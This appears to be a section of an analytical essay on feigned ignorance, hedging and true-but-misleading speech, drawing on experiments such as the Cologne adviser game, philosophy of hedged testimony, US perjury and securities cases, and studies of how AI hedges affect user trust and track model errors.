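In normal conversation, the listener assumes that the speaker is willing to share what she knows, so he concludes that she doesn't know the "all" claim to be true, or ¬K(all). In the game show, he knows that the host isn't willing to name the box, so he learns nothing about her knowledge. The rules do allow her to say that the money isn't in both boxes, since that doesn't reveal where it is. If he assumes that she could tell him either "both" or "not both", he can conclude "not both".

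That last assumption is the weak point, and Marty and colleagues admit that a host who knows both boxes hold money but isn't willing to say so could give the same hint. They reply that uncertain listeners strengthen what they hear as far as the context allows. This is plausible for a host whose hints are supposed to help, but less so for an inspector who has a failed repair to hide and isn't willing to communicate "not all". Her manager would have to infer "not all" by asking what she gains from being vague instead.

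Researchers disagree about whether listeners draw implicatures from an opponent at all. Dulcinati and Pouscoulous, in *Quantity implicatures in a competitive game*, set out two predictions. Grice's account implies that a rational hearer shouldn't expect an uncooperative speaker to be informative, and so shouldn't draw the inference. Work by Sperber and others implies that the hearer draws it anyway and then decides whether to believe it. Dulcinati found that people drew fewer implicatures from a competitor than from a partner, which gives some support to Grice's account, though listeners who drew the inference and then rejected it might give the same answers.

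Whether a vague answer counts as a claim of ignorance seems to depend on whether the speaker owes a full answer. Fox contrasts his game-show example with a trial. A prosecutor asks a defendant whether he has a Swiss bank account in his name, and he replies, "Either under my name or under my secretary's." Everyone in the room knows the two are opponents, but the prosecutor can still ask, "Do you seriously expect us to believe that you don't know?" A defendant under questioning has to tell what he knows, so his vague answer implies that he knows no more. The game-show host has no such duty, so the same kind of answer from her implies nothing about her knowledge. An inspector hired to report on three machines is in the defendant's position. If she answers vaguely, her manager will understand that she is claiming ignorance, though he may not believe her.

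## How often do people feign ignorance, and what does punishing lies do?

The inspectors in the last calculation lied whenever it helped them, but many real people won't lie even when they would benefit and nobody could catch them. They may also be more reluctant to tell some lies than others. Saying "The third machine is fine" about a machine that failed is a direct lie. Feigned ignorance, or falsely claiming not to know, is an evasive lie. In *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication*, Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner (2017) measured how often people choose each kind, and what they do when only the direct lie carries a fine.

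The motivating example is financial advice. If an adviser who earns a commission tells a customer that an investment is sound, a regulator can later compare her words with what happened. If she says that she doesn't know, the regulator would have to prove that she did.

### The adviser's game

In the experiment, investment conditions are good or bad with equal probability, and the adviser learns which with probability 0.6. If she does, she sends the investor a ready-made message saying that conditions are good, that they are bad or, in some versions of the game, "I do not know the investment conditions in this period". If she doesn't, the computer sends that last message. The investor sees only the message and decides whether to invest.

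The adviser earns 11 units of experimental money if the investor invests and 8 if he doesn't, whatever the conditions. The investor earns 12 by investing in good conditions, 3 by investing in bad ones and 6 by staying out. With no information, he would earn 7.5 on average by investing, so an honest "I do not know" gives him a reason to invest. An adviser who knows conditions are bad can therefore gain by feigning ignorance.

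The 282 participants, in Cologne, kept the same role for ten rounds and never met the same partner twice in a row. About half played with only the "good" and "bad" messages, while in the other half advisers could also claim ignorance. Within each half, some groups played with a fine of 1 unit, which the adviser paid whenever she had misstated the conditions and the investor had invested. Even with the fine, a successful direct lie earned her more than honesty did, 10 units instead of 8. She was never fined for falsely claiming ignorance.

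### Who lies, who evades and who tells the truth

Khalmetski and colleagues first modelled an adviser who has seen that conditions are bad. In simplified form, her three options are worth:

Direct lie ("good"): G − θ·D

Evasive lie ("I do not know"): N − θ·E

Truth ("bad"): 0

G and N are the money she expects to gain from each lie. D and E are the psychological burdens of a direct and an evasive lie, and θ is how much this adviser minds lying. Telling the truth earns her nothing extra because nobody should invest after hearing "bad".

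She prefers an evasive lie to the truth if θ is below N/E, and a direct lie to an evasive one if θ is below (G − N)/(D − E). If the second cutoff is the lower one, advisers divide into three groups. Those who mind lying least lie outright, a middle group feigns ignorance, and the rest tell the truth. Rearranging the cutoffs shows when the middle group exists:

D/E > G/N

An adviser has reason to feign ignorance instead of lying directly only if the direct lie would make her feel worse by a larger factor than it would raise her profit. In the game without the fine, advisers expected 83% of investors to invest after "good" and 41% after "I do not know". Feigning ignorance was therefore worth about half as much as a direct lie, so it made sense only for advisers who would feel at least twice as bad about lying directly.

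A fine on direct lies lowers G, so some advisers who would have lied outright stop doing so. They feign ignorance instead, because that is the nearest alternative and the fine doesn't directly change N/E, the boundary between feigning ignorance and telling the truth. Truth-telling rises only indirectly. As more advisers feign ignorance, investors trust claims of ignorance less, N falls, and the advisers most reluctant to feign ignorance tell the truth instead. If advisers can't claim ignorance, those deterred by the fine tell the truth, as intended.

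### What the fine changed

When conditions were good, advisers said so 99.3% of the time. When they were bad, advisers chose as follows:

| Version of the game | Said "good" | Claimed not to know | Said "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages, no fine | 70.3% | not possible | 29.7% |
| Two messages, fine | 50.0% | not possible | 50.0% |
| Three messages, no fine | 62.8% | 11.4% | 25.8% |
| Three messages, fine | 49.4% | 26.7% | 23.9% |

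With two messages available, the fine shifted a fifth of all answers from lies to the truth. With three, it reduced direct lying by 13 percentage points and more than doubled feigned ignorance, while truth-telling barely changed.

The option to feign ignorance made little difference by itself. Without the fine, adding it raised the share of dishonest answers only from 70% to 74%. With the fine, adding it raised that share from 50% to 76%. So advisers in this game seldom feigned ignorance when a direct lie was free, but many did so to escape a small penalty. (Developers who penalise AI systems for wrong answers may face a similar problem, which a later section takes up.)

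Khalmetski and colleagues conclude that the evasive option completely cancelled the fine's benefit. That is right over all ten rounds combined, but truth-telling was 10 points lower with the fine than without it in the first five rounds and 7 points higher in the last five, though the later increase wasn't statistically significant. Advisers gradually learned that fewer investors were acting on "I do not know", and fewer advisers said it, as the model predicts. In the three-message game, the drop in direct lying was only weakly significant, while the evidence for a rise in feigned ignorance was stronger.

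Investors trusted "I do not know" less when advisers could fake it. When the message could only be honest, 71% to 74% of them invested after hearing it, compared with 51% when advisers could fake it and 39% when there was also a fine. They may have become too wary. Out of 100 rounds with the fine, about 40 advisers really didn't know, and about 8 of the 30 who had seen bad conditions pretended not to know. Five out of six claims of ignorance were therefore true, and an investor who acted on them would have earned about 6.75 units on average, against 6 for staying out. By the same arithmetic, a third of the "good" messages were false, yet 93% of investors acted on those, which was sensible because investing after "good" earned about 9 units. The people hurt by the investors' caution were mostly advisers who had truthfully said they didn't know.

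If a heavier fine had wiped out the whole commission, and everyone who lied outright had feigned ignorance instead, there would have been about 63 claims of ignorance in 100 rounds, 23 of them false. Conditions would have been good in only 20 of the 63. An investor needs a one-in-three chance of good conditions to break even, so he would have done slightly better not to invest after any such claim. That would eventually have pushed some of the feigners towards the truth, but only by making honest claims of ignorance useless to the investor as well.

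### Is feigned ignorance an easier lie to tell?

Few advisers seem to have feigned ignorance because they thought it would pay better than a fined lie. Before choosing a message, 81% of advisers said they expected to earn more from saying "good", even with the fine, as did 80% of those who feigned ignorance. They were right, as direct lies earned an average of 9.78 units and evasive ones 8.92. Khalmetski and colleagues also described the game to 160 students who hadn't played it. Of the 147 who thought at least one of the messages was a lie, 68% judged the direct lie worse and 15% the evasive one.

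This still leaves open whether people find feigned ignorance acceptable or only prefer it to a direct lie when offered both. *Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) removed that comparison by giving each person only one way to deceive. Its three online experiments had 3,615 participants, who each played once. A wheel with 11 red and 9 blue segments picks a colour, which the sender usually sees. She earns £2 if the receiver guesses red and £1 if he guesses blue, while he earns £2 only if he guesses correctly. When the segment is blue, she can say so or send one deceptive message. Depending on her group, that message is "The segment is RED", "I don't know the colour of the segment", "The segment was more likely to be RED than BLUE" or a blank.

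The third of these is a partial truth. It correctly describes the wheel before the spin, but the sender has already seen that the segment is blue. An inspector could do the same by saying "Machines of this age usually pass" about a machine she watched fail.

In the first experiment, receivers who got an evasive message could never be sure whether the sender had known the colour. In the second, senders knew that the receiver would find out afterwards. These are approximate shares of senders who chose to deceive:

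| Deceptive message available | Receiver can't find out | Receiver will find out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lie | 45% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | 51% | 45% |
| Partial truth | 56% | 50% |
| Silence | 54% | 45% |

(Alempaki and colleagues state the two figures for silence. The other six follow from their test statistics and could be a point or so out.)

People deceived least often when they had to lie outright, which agrees with the Cologne result. Of the evasions, feigned ignorance was closest in frequency to direct lying, and the difference was not reliable in either experiment. Partial truth was reliably more common than direct lying in both. Alempaki and colleagues expected feigned ignorance to be closer to direct lying because "I don't know" is still a false statement, and some people mind saying false things whether or not they mislead anybody. This also fits a pilot survey in which 201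 people rated direct lies the most deceptive, followed by feigned ignorance, partial truth and silence.

The two studies' results are more similar than they look. In Cologne, adding feigned ignorance as an option raised dishonesty by 4 points when there was no fine. Online, replacing the direct lie with feigned ignorance raised it by about 5 points. Together, they suggest that most people who won't tell a direct lie won't feign ignorance either. Feigning ignorance mainly attracts people who were already willing to deceive, when direct lies become more expensive.

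Online senders expected "I don't know" to persuade about 13 percentage points fewer receivers than a direct lie, so they didn't choose evasion for the money. In the third experiment, which tested receivers, the gap was about 23 points after adjusting for what receivers believed. Receivers thought senders were equally likely to deceive whichever message was available, but they were much more willing to act on a message that told them what to guess. A partial truth persuaded more of them than "I don't know" or silence did.

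Alempaki and colleagues suggest that feigned ignorance in the Cologne game had a higher expected payoff than a direct lie, which would weaken the earlier evidence about conscience. But the earnings and beliefs that Khalmetski and colleagues report show that the direct lie had the higher expected payoff.

After adjusting for beliefs and background, deception was 8.5 points lower when senders knew that the receiver would find out. When each message was analyzed separately, only the fall in silence was reliable. The second experiment also took place seven weeks after the first, so something else may have changed. Among senders whose only way to deceive was to feign ignorance, at least 40% still did so when they knew that the receiver, whom they would never meet again, would learn the truth.

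### Misleading an opponent with true words

The messages in these games gave players little chance to create false implicatures, for example by saying "Some of the machines passed" when all of them did. *Strategies of Deception* (Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous, 2019) tested whether people use such sentences against an opponent, and which ones.

Their 103 participants described cards to a partner. On each trial they saw one card with a green border and one with a red border, and the partner, who couldn't see the borders, had to find the green one. Participants completed the sentence "The green card is the card where..." with one of three endings. Some wanted the partner to succeed, and others earned more if the partner picked the red card. On some trials the misleading ending was true. For example, if every object on the green card is a key and only a few on the red card are, "Some of the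 objects are keys" is true of the green card, but a listener who infers "not all" will pick the red one. On other trials the misleading ending was false. One ending was always useless to the partner because it fitted both cards or neither.

The partner was a computer program, though Franke and colleagues told participants otherwise until the end. In a training round, some of the competing participants met a trusting partner who took every description at face value, and others met a contrary one who always chose the opposite card. The main analysis covers only the 38 of 64 competing participants who chose the best reply to their partner at least half the time in training. That excludes many people who were confused and perhaps a few who were deliberately unpredictable.

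Participants who had worked out their partner's habits did mislead with true sentences. They misled with number words as reliably as with lies, for example by using "Five of the objects are blue" when more than five were blue. Overall, they misled less consistently with "some" and with descriptions such as "All of the objects in the top row are blue", which suggests that other rows differ. This difference disappeared among participants who expected the partner to draw implicatures and had met the trusting version of him. People seem to mislead with an implicature when they are confident that the listener will draw it.

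When all three passed, an inspector can therefore mislead more dependably by saying "Two passed" than "Some passed". Saying "Two passed" is also riskier, because Franke and colleagues take their result as evidence that "two" simply means "exactly two". If they are right, her statement is false.

Everyone in the card game knew that the describer could see the borders, so she couldn't plead ignorance. The closest she could come was to choose the useless ending, which left her partner to guess. Participants who understood their partner mostly preferred to steer him. Franke and colleagues describe an earlier game, with pictures instead of sentences, in which the receiver didn't know whose side the speaker was on. Speakers in that game misled receivers they expected to be trusting and gave uninformative hints to those they expected to be suspicious. We might therefore expect speakers to give vague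 answers or claim ignorance when they think a definite claim won't be believed.

### What changes outside the laboratory

In all these games, speakers hardly ever suffered later for their lies. The online senders played once, and the Cologne advisers changed partners every round so that nobody could build a reputation. Repeated dealings would make feigned ignorance easier to detect, because a listener may be unable to disprove a single claim but can disprove a series of them. An honest Cologne adviser would say "I do not know" in 40% of rounds, and conditions would turn out good in half of those. One who feigned ignorance whenever she saw bad conditions would say it in 70% of rounds, and conditions would be bad in 71% of them. An investor who dealt with her for a few dozen rounds could notice. A manager who uses the same inspector every month could do the same if he keeps a record of when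 she says she doesn't know.

But a speaker who cares about her reputation won't necessarily become more honest. Alempaki and colleagues cite an experiment by Tergiman and Villeval in which managers switched from detectable lies to deniable ones when lying could do more harm to their reputations, much as the fine did in Cologne. They also cite research on company disclosure suggesting that managers with a reputation for being uninformed meet less scepticism. An inspector might then benefit from being known for often not getting to the third machine, if her clients tolerate it.

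Real speakers, unlike participants choosing from ready-made messages, can also hedge, change the subject or answer a slightly different question. The popularity of partial truth online suggests that many would prefer this to claiming ignorance outright. If so, the Cologne figure of 27% understates how much evasion a fine would cause. Ready-made messages may also distort people's choices. In an earlier study with a similar game, reported by Khalmetski and colleagues, the rate of direct lying depended on whether people wrote their own messages, but the rate of evasive lying did not.

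The most important difference between the Cologne advisers and paid experts may be that the advisers couldn't help being ignorant. The computer decided what they saw, so "I do not know" never sounded like an admission of failure. A paid expert who doesn't know has often failed to do her job. Khalmetski and colleagues draw on this in their main practical suggestion, to set stricter standards for what advisers must know. Fewer advisers would then be honestly ignorant, so, as in Dye's model, false claims of ignorance would be less believable. A firm could also punish ignorance itself. If every inspector has to sign for all three machines, one who says "I couldn't tell you about the third" either contradicts her signature or admits that she skipped part of the work.

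## Is feigned ignorance a lie, and who answers for it?

Suppose again that an inspector watched the third machine fail but hasn't signed for it. She can still hide what she knows, and whether she lies depends on her words.

If she says "I don't know whether the third one failed", she is lying. The sentence is about her own mind instead of the machine, but she knows it is false. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk lists the leading definitions of lying: saying what you know to be false, saying what you don't believe, and deliberately presenting yourself as believing what you don't. Her statement meets all three.

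If the manager asks whether the third machine failed and she answers "I think so", she is telling the truth, because she does think so, but she misleads him because he will conclude that she isn't sure. "I think it passed" would be a lie, because she thinks the opposite. "I checked the first two, and both passed" is also true, but it misleads him by omission, since he will conclude that she never got to the third.

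### A norm that allows understating

van Elswyk accounts for the difference between the first two answers with a social norm, which he calls the positional norm. It requires a speaker to use a sentence only if she really is in the epistemic position that the sentence signals. A plain "The third one failed" signals knowledge, so she has to know it. "I think" requires only that she thinks it, "probably" that it is probable for her, and "it is possible that" that it is possible for her.

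A speaker can break this norm by suggesting the opposite of what she believes, as when she watches the third machine fail and then says it probably passed. She can also break it by overstating, as when she says flatly that it passed when she is only guessing. Understating doesn't break it. Anyone who knows that the machine failed also thinks that it failed, so saying "I think it failed" meets the requirement.

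Likewise, a listener who has only the speaker's word to go on is entitled to a position no stronger than the one she signalled. He may believe that the third one failed if she says "It failed, I believe", but not if she says "It's possible that the third one failed". Van Elswyk's reason is that her testimony gives him only as much backing as she claimed, and somebody with only that much backing shouldn't take a stronger position. He can do so if he has evidence of his own. For example, a manager who has learned over the years that his inspector says "probably" about things she knows can discount the word.

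A hedge also reduces what the speaker has to defend. An inspector who says "Probably the third one failed" has to explain only why it is probable. Her hedge limits how far a listener can rely on her when he repeats the claim. If he tells the mechanic that the third machine failed, the mechanic may ask how he knows. He can refer the mechanic to the inspector if she said so plainly, but if she said only that it was possible, he has to justify the claim himself.

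An inspector who knows and hedges anyway therefore has less to defend, and her manager is entitled to believe less. Van Elswyk concludes that "the speaker's strategic gain is the hearer's epistemic loss." She also risks little by hedging, because she can nearly always say that she had doubts and wanted to be open about them. He makes an exception for speakers who hedge because people punish members of their group for sounding sure, and he counts them as silenced.

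### Understating is not innocent

The more she understates what she knows, the less the manager learns. If she says "I think so", he can still believe that the machine failed and call the mechanic. If she says "It's possible that the third one failed", he may learn nothing. The positional norm permits both answers but forbids "I don't know whether it failed", which is about as uninformative as "It's possible". So the norm is a poor guide to how much a speaker withholds.

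van Elswyk concedes part of this in a footnote. A speaker who signals one position plausibly implicates that she isn't in any stronger one, much as "some" implicates "not all". "I think so" then implicates that she doesn't know. If she does know, she misleads, and van Elswyk allows that norms other than the positional one may condemn her.

Haziza (2022), in *Assertion, Implicature, and Iterated Knowledge*, defends such a norm, arguing that one may implicate something only if one knows it. The inspector can't know that she is ignorant, because she isn't. On this account, her "I think so" breaks the same kind of rule that a liar breaks, even though it is true.

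The argument for the rule is modelled on the argument that speakers must know what they plainly state. When Ann suggests trying a wine and Bob says "I don't drink cheap wine", he implicates that this wine is cheap. As with the petrol station that might not be open, he can cancel the implicature by adding "but I don't know if this wine is cheap". Haziza explains this by saying that implicating something commits you to knowing it. Listeners also challenge implicatures as they challenge statements. Ann can ask "How do you know this wine is cheap?", and if Bob admits that he doesn't know, he has withdrawn the suggestion.

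Ann asks whether her lottery ticket won, and Bob, who hasn't seen the result, says "Sorry. Better luck next time." Ann can fairly complain when she learns that he was guessing, even if the ticket did lose. The seller of spare parts who says "Some passed" without opening the third machine is in Bob's position. She has suggested that the machine failed without knowing whether it did, and she isn't excused if it turns out to be broken.

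Haziza concludes only that if plain statements require knowledge, so do implicatures. Mandelkern and Dorst, who hold that people may assert whatever they believe, would deny that plain statements require knowledge. Their view wouldn't excuse the inspector, though, since she doesn't believe that she is ignorant either. Sander's position gives her a better defence, because if the manager's conclusion about her knowledge isn't an implicature, a rule about implicatures doesn't apply to it.

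### Do hedges exist to protect the speaker?

This criticism of the strategic hedger assumes that hedges are meant to inform the listener. The linguist McCready proposed in 2015 that they are meant to protect the speaker. On that view, a hedge keeps a statement off the speaker's record, so she gains no credit if it is true and loses none if it is false. Escaping blame would then be the normal use of a hedge.

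van Elswyk has two objections. The first is that an expression survives only if speakers and listeners both gain from it. If hedges did nothing but protect speakers, listeners would know this, being speakers themselves, and would take a hedge as a sign of possible deceit. Hedged statements would lose their value as evidence, and people would stop making them. On his own account both sides gain, because without hedges a speaker who merely thinks something would have to keep quiet or pass herself off as knowing it. The second objection is that English already has phrases that only protect the speaker, such as "You didn't hear this from me, but" and "Don't hold me to this, but". These don't make her sound any less informed.

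The second objection seems better, because the first overlooks how much a listener learns when a speaker won't stake her reputation on a claim. Usually she refuses because she is unsure, so her caution is evidence even if self-protection is her only motive. McCready's description also fits the hedging witness in Pozzi and Mazzarella's experiments fairly well, since his credibility hardly changed whichever way the facts came out. On either theory, the strategic hedger depends on honest ones, because her hedge avoids suspicion only as long as most people who hedge really are unsure.

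### What the plea of ignorance admits

Some speakers claim ignorance only after being caught. In *Truthfully Misleading*, Reboul lists this among the excuses for true but vague words.

This excuse is weaker than it looks under Haziza's rule. Suppose the parts seller said "Some passed", the manager scrapped a sound machine, and the seller now pleads that she never knew about the third. If her words implicated that one had failed, she admits she conveyed something she didn't know, which clears her of deceit but leaves her open to a charge of carelessness. To escape both charges, she must insist that she meant to convey only her ignorance. Her words fit that reading too, so the manager will struggle to show that she is lying now. Haziza answers such cases by saying that deniability makes it easier to get away with breaking a rule but doesn't show that no rule existed.

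*Truthfully Misleading* reports a 2018 study by Mazzarella and colleagues in which participants punished speakers who had asserted something false more than speakers who had only implicated it, and were less willing to trust those who had asserted it afterwards. Speakers who had presupposed the falsehood, as in "now that he has stopped drinking", fared as badly as those who had asserted it. Reboul's explanation is that a false presupposition keeps the sentence containing it from being true, while a false implicature does not.

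### Why "I don't know" is hard to refute

In December 2012 the French budget minister, Jérôme Cahuzac, told parliament that he had never had an account in a foreign country. Reboul contrasts him with the Swiss-bank witness because Cahuzac had denied a fact, so he had no defence left once his accounts in Switzerland, Singapore and the Isle of Man came to light.

A denial of knowledge is harder to refute than a false claim about the world. Suppose a manager asks an employee whether the third machine passed its test. If she says "The third one passed", he can check by testing the machine. Testing it won't refute "I don't know whether it passed", because the machine could be broken without her knowing. He has to show that she once knew the result, perhaps from a test sheet, and that she still knew it when he asked, which gets harder with every month that passes. "I think so" is safer still for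 her, because it is true and he would have to show that she was surer than she sounded.

American courts face the same difficulty when a witness under oath claims not to remember. In principle, a false claim can still be prosecuted as any of three separate federal crimes listed by the Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress: making false statements in matters before a federal agency, committing perjury, and making false declarations to a grand jury or court.

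A false claim not to remember is difficult to prove. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, the government must prove both that the witness once knew the fact and that he must have remembered it when he testified. A short gap between the event and the testimony helps, as does evidence that he remembered other things from the same time or earlier, or that he mentioned the event just before or after testifying.

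Perjury law traditionally requires more than one witness's word that a statement was false. The manual explains that courts don't apply this rule to false claims of forgetting. Nobody can give direct evidence of what the defendant believed, so circumstantial evidence is enough. The D.C. Circuit had already taken this approach in *Behrle v. United States* (1938), where a witness said he didn't remember facts he had earlier sworn to.

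### Two witnesses who couldn't recall

*United States v. Ponticelli* (1980), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, contains two matched examples. Alfred Ponticelli had testified before a grand jury investigating a loan shark called Werber. Asked whether Werber had wanted him to collect money from four people on a handwritten list, he said "Not that I can recall" and "Not that I remember". He also said that he couldn't remember where the list had come from and that he had thought the FBI planted it.

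A jury convicted Ponticelli, and he appealed, arguing that he had testified only about his memory and opinions, which nobody could prove false. The judges replied that juries decide what was in a defendant's mind every day, and that if Ponticelli were right, a witness could deceive a grand jury "simply by prefacing each sentence with the words 'I believe.'"

The judges then considered the evidence that he remembered. FBI agents had watched Werber produce a paper of the same size in a coffee shop, and a week later they found the list on Ponticelli, with his own handwriting on it. He had a reason to remember it, because Werber had told him he could keep whatever he collected. Werber also testified that Ponticelli had told him in advance he would claim not to know where the list came from. The judges upheld the conviction, with its sentence of a year and a day.

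Ponticelli relied on an earlier case, *United States v. Clizer*. Clizer belonged to a farmers' organisation whose members the authorities suspected of setting fires. He told a grand jury that he hadn't had dynamite on a certain date, and that he didn't recall telling a fellow member to get rid of an incriminating rifle casing. A jury convicted him on both statements. The appeals court upheld the conviction for denying he had dynamite but overturned the other, because the only evidence that he remembered the conversation came from a single informer.

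Forgetting can also serve as a defence to a direct lie. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Chen* (1991), a contractor in Guam had told a grand jury that he had never given a certain official any cash, property or gifts. When prosecutors charged him with lying, his lawyers wanted the judge to tell the jury that bad memory could explain a false answer, since the alleged payments were eight years old. The appeals judges were content with a general instruction that he must have known his answer was false, which would have required an acquittal if the jury believed that he had forgotten. (The Justice Department's manual cites this case for its two-part test, although Chen never testified that he couldn't remember.)

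A witness who says nothing false is in a much stronger position. The Swiss-bank witness, Bronston (Reboul spells it "Bronson"), answered a question about himself with a true statement about his company. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not perjury, even if he meant to mislead. The lawyer must notice that a witness has evaded the question and "flush out the whole truth with the tools of adversary examination." So under oath, "I don't know" can be a crime where "I checked the first two, and both passed" is not, and the questioner who failed to ask about the third machine becomes responsible for the second answer.

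### Opinions that imply a basis

An investor reading a company's documents can't cross-examine anyone. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a company is liable for when it hedges in writing. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told buyers of its shares that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, under a statute that covers both untrue statements of fact and omissions that make a statement misleading. The statute doesn't require buyers to prove intent to deceive.

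On untrue statements, the Court's answer comes close to the positional norm. If a rival has a better set, "Our TVs have the highest resolution available" is false, but "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available" can still be true. The speaker is affirming that she holds the belief, so the second statement is false if she knows that a rival's set is better. Nobody disputed that Omnicare's belief was sincere.

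The majority went further than the norm does on omissions. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a reasonable investor may take a sincere opinion to convey something about how the speaker reached it, rejecting Omnicare's argument that such an opinion conveys only the speaker's state of mind and so can never mislead. "We believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead if the company had never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. A company needn't mention every doubt, and it wouldn't be misleading to omit one junior lawyer's objection if six senior colleagues approved. Detail matters too, since "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a closer look than "I believe we have enough supply".

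By this reasoning, a speaker can use a hedge to feign knowledge as well as ignorance. An inspector who says "I think the third one is sound" seems cautious but also suggests that she has looked at it. If she never opened it, her hedge is sincere but still misleads her manager. The majority traced the idea to older law, including an English judgment of 1884 in which Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that when one side knows the facts better, its opinion implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. An inspector reporting to her customer is plainly the side that knows the facts better.

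Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the majority about untrue statements but disagreed about much of the rest. He accepted that an expert's opinion implies an investigation, but only one that the expert thinks adequate. In his view, an inspector who honestly believes that listening to the motor is enough misleads nobody by saying "I think it's sound". In the majority's view, whether she misleads depends on what a reasonable customer would expect her to have done. Scalia complained that ordinary phrases of doubt would no longer be enough, and he wondered whether a careful speaker would now have to write "in my highly tentative estimation". Kagan answered that a company need only disclose the basis of its opinion or make clear how tentative it is. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide, among other things, whether Omnicare should have mentioned that one of its lawyers had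 warned about a particular contract.

A similar rule covers partial reports. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a company that stored high-sulphur fuel oil had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel in its offering documents. Its share price fell 41% when it later announced that customers were renting less storage. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that, under the main anti-fraud rule for trading in securities, investors can't sue over silence alone but can sue over half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information." "I checked the first two, and both passed" fits that description well when the speaker also saw the third fail.

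Economists' models of disclosure treat silence and a claim of ignorance as equivalent. Under this rule they differ, because a company that says it doesn't know has made a statement, which can be untrue. An informed seller who wants to hide bad news is therefore safer in court if she says nothing, provided her silence doesn't make her other statements misleading. The regulator can still pursue her if she had a duty to report the news.

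## What do users conclude from how sure an AI system sounds?

An inspector who says "I think the third one is sound" conveys something about how she inspected it, and a court may hold her to that. People now put many such questions to AI systems, which use the same phrases or, more often, leave them out. Most of these systems run on language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text. How sure an answer sounds changes what users do with it, but it reveals rather little about whether the answer is right. (Whether a system also chooses how sure to sound is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

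### The same answer with and without a hedge

The best-known experiment on this is "I'm Not Sure, But..." (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among its 404 participants, first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") made people agree less often with an AI system and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) also reports that hedging reduced agreement in the experiment, but cites it as showing no gain in accuracy.

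The evidence that the two kinds of hedge have different effects is also weaker than it looks, because one effect can be significant and the other not without the two differing significantly from each other. A difference would make sense, though, because "I'm not sure" describes the system's own uncertainty, while "It's not clear" suggests that nobody knows. A user who believes that nobody knows has less reason to look for a better source. The two later experiments did not compare the two forms.

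In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared AI explanations that used impersonal hedges like "might" and "seems" with ones that used emphatic wording like "definitely" and "it is evident that". Each of their 800 participants saw a picture of a social situation, an AI system's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. In most cases the researchers had made the reasoning faulty by leaving out a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

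When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 50% of participants said yes after the hedged version, 47% after a neutral one and 41% after the emphatic one, so emphasis reduced scrutiny more than hedging increased it. Tone hardly changed how much they agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system. These averages seem to include reasoning with no planted fault, where about 15% of participants reported an error anyway, so emphasis may partly have made people less inclined to object to anything. But emphasis had its largest effect on missing steps, the fault people found hardest to notice.

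Poelitz and colleagues used recorded puzzle games in which a person told an AI system which pieces to place. The person could see the finished pattern but not the system's board. The system had picked the wrong piece about 64% of the time. In the new study, 210 people took the instructor's role and chose whether to accept or question each move. The moves were the same for every group, but each group saw a different version of the message or the board.

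| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves | How sure the system sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original message | 78% | 79% | 85.5 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% | 85.7 |
| The same, with hedges on moves known to be wrong | 36% | 74% | 58.5 |
| The same, with hedges based on the system's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% | 56.6 |
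| The original message and the board itself | 30% | 65% | 83.3 |

Participants who saw the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped even without a hedge, because participants could compare it with what the instructor had asked for. When the description also hedged on wrong moves, they did about as well as participants who could see the board.

But the researchers had used the answer key to place those hedges, which a working system can't do. When they placed hedges based on the system's own uncertainty instead, the system sounded just as unsure, but participants judged the moves no better than with the description alone. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, hardly more than the share among all moves. For the 13 hedged moves that were right, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

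A display can also mark uncertainty without words. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marks on individual words or word fragments made people agree with an AI system more, without helping them find its errors. One possible reason is that the unmarked words then look checked. Marks on relations within the answer led people to click fewer links, do fewer web searches and report relying more on the system.

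### How much a hedge reveals

A hedge makes users doubt an answer, so hedges help only if they tend to appear in wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do. The researchers asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, without asking how sure the models were. Raters judged whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Each question appeared once in full and once with its subject missing, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers counted separately the cases where a model asked for clarification or declined to answer.

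Of the wrong answers, 75% carried no hedge. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Seen from the user's side, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. Out of every 1,000 answers, the numbers would be roughly these:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 62 | 109 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 495 | 334 | 40% |
| All answers | 557 | 443 | 44% |

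Before looking at the wording, a user should expect 44% of the answers to be wrong. That figure rises to 64% for hedged answers but falls only to 40% for unhedged ones. The drop is small because the model usually doesn't hedge, whether it is right or wrong. A user who threw out every hedged answer would lose 62 right ones and still keep three quarters of the wrong ones.

The usefulness of a hedge also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model hedged at the same rates but got only one answer in ten wrong. A hedged answer would then be wrong about 20% of the time and an unhedged one about 9%, so a user who distrusted every hedged answer would reject four right answers for each wrong one.

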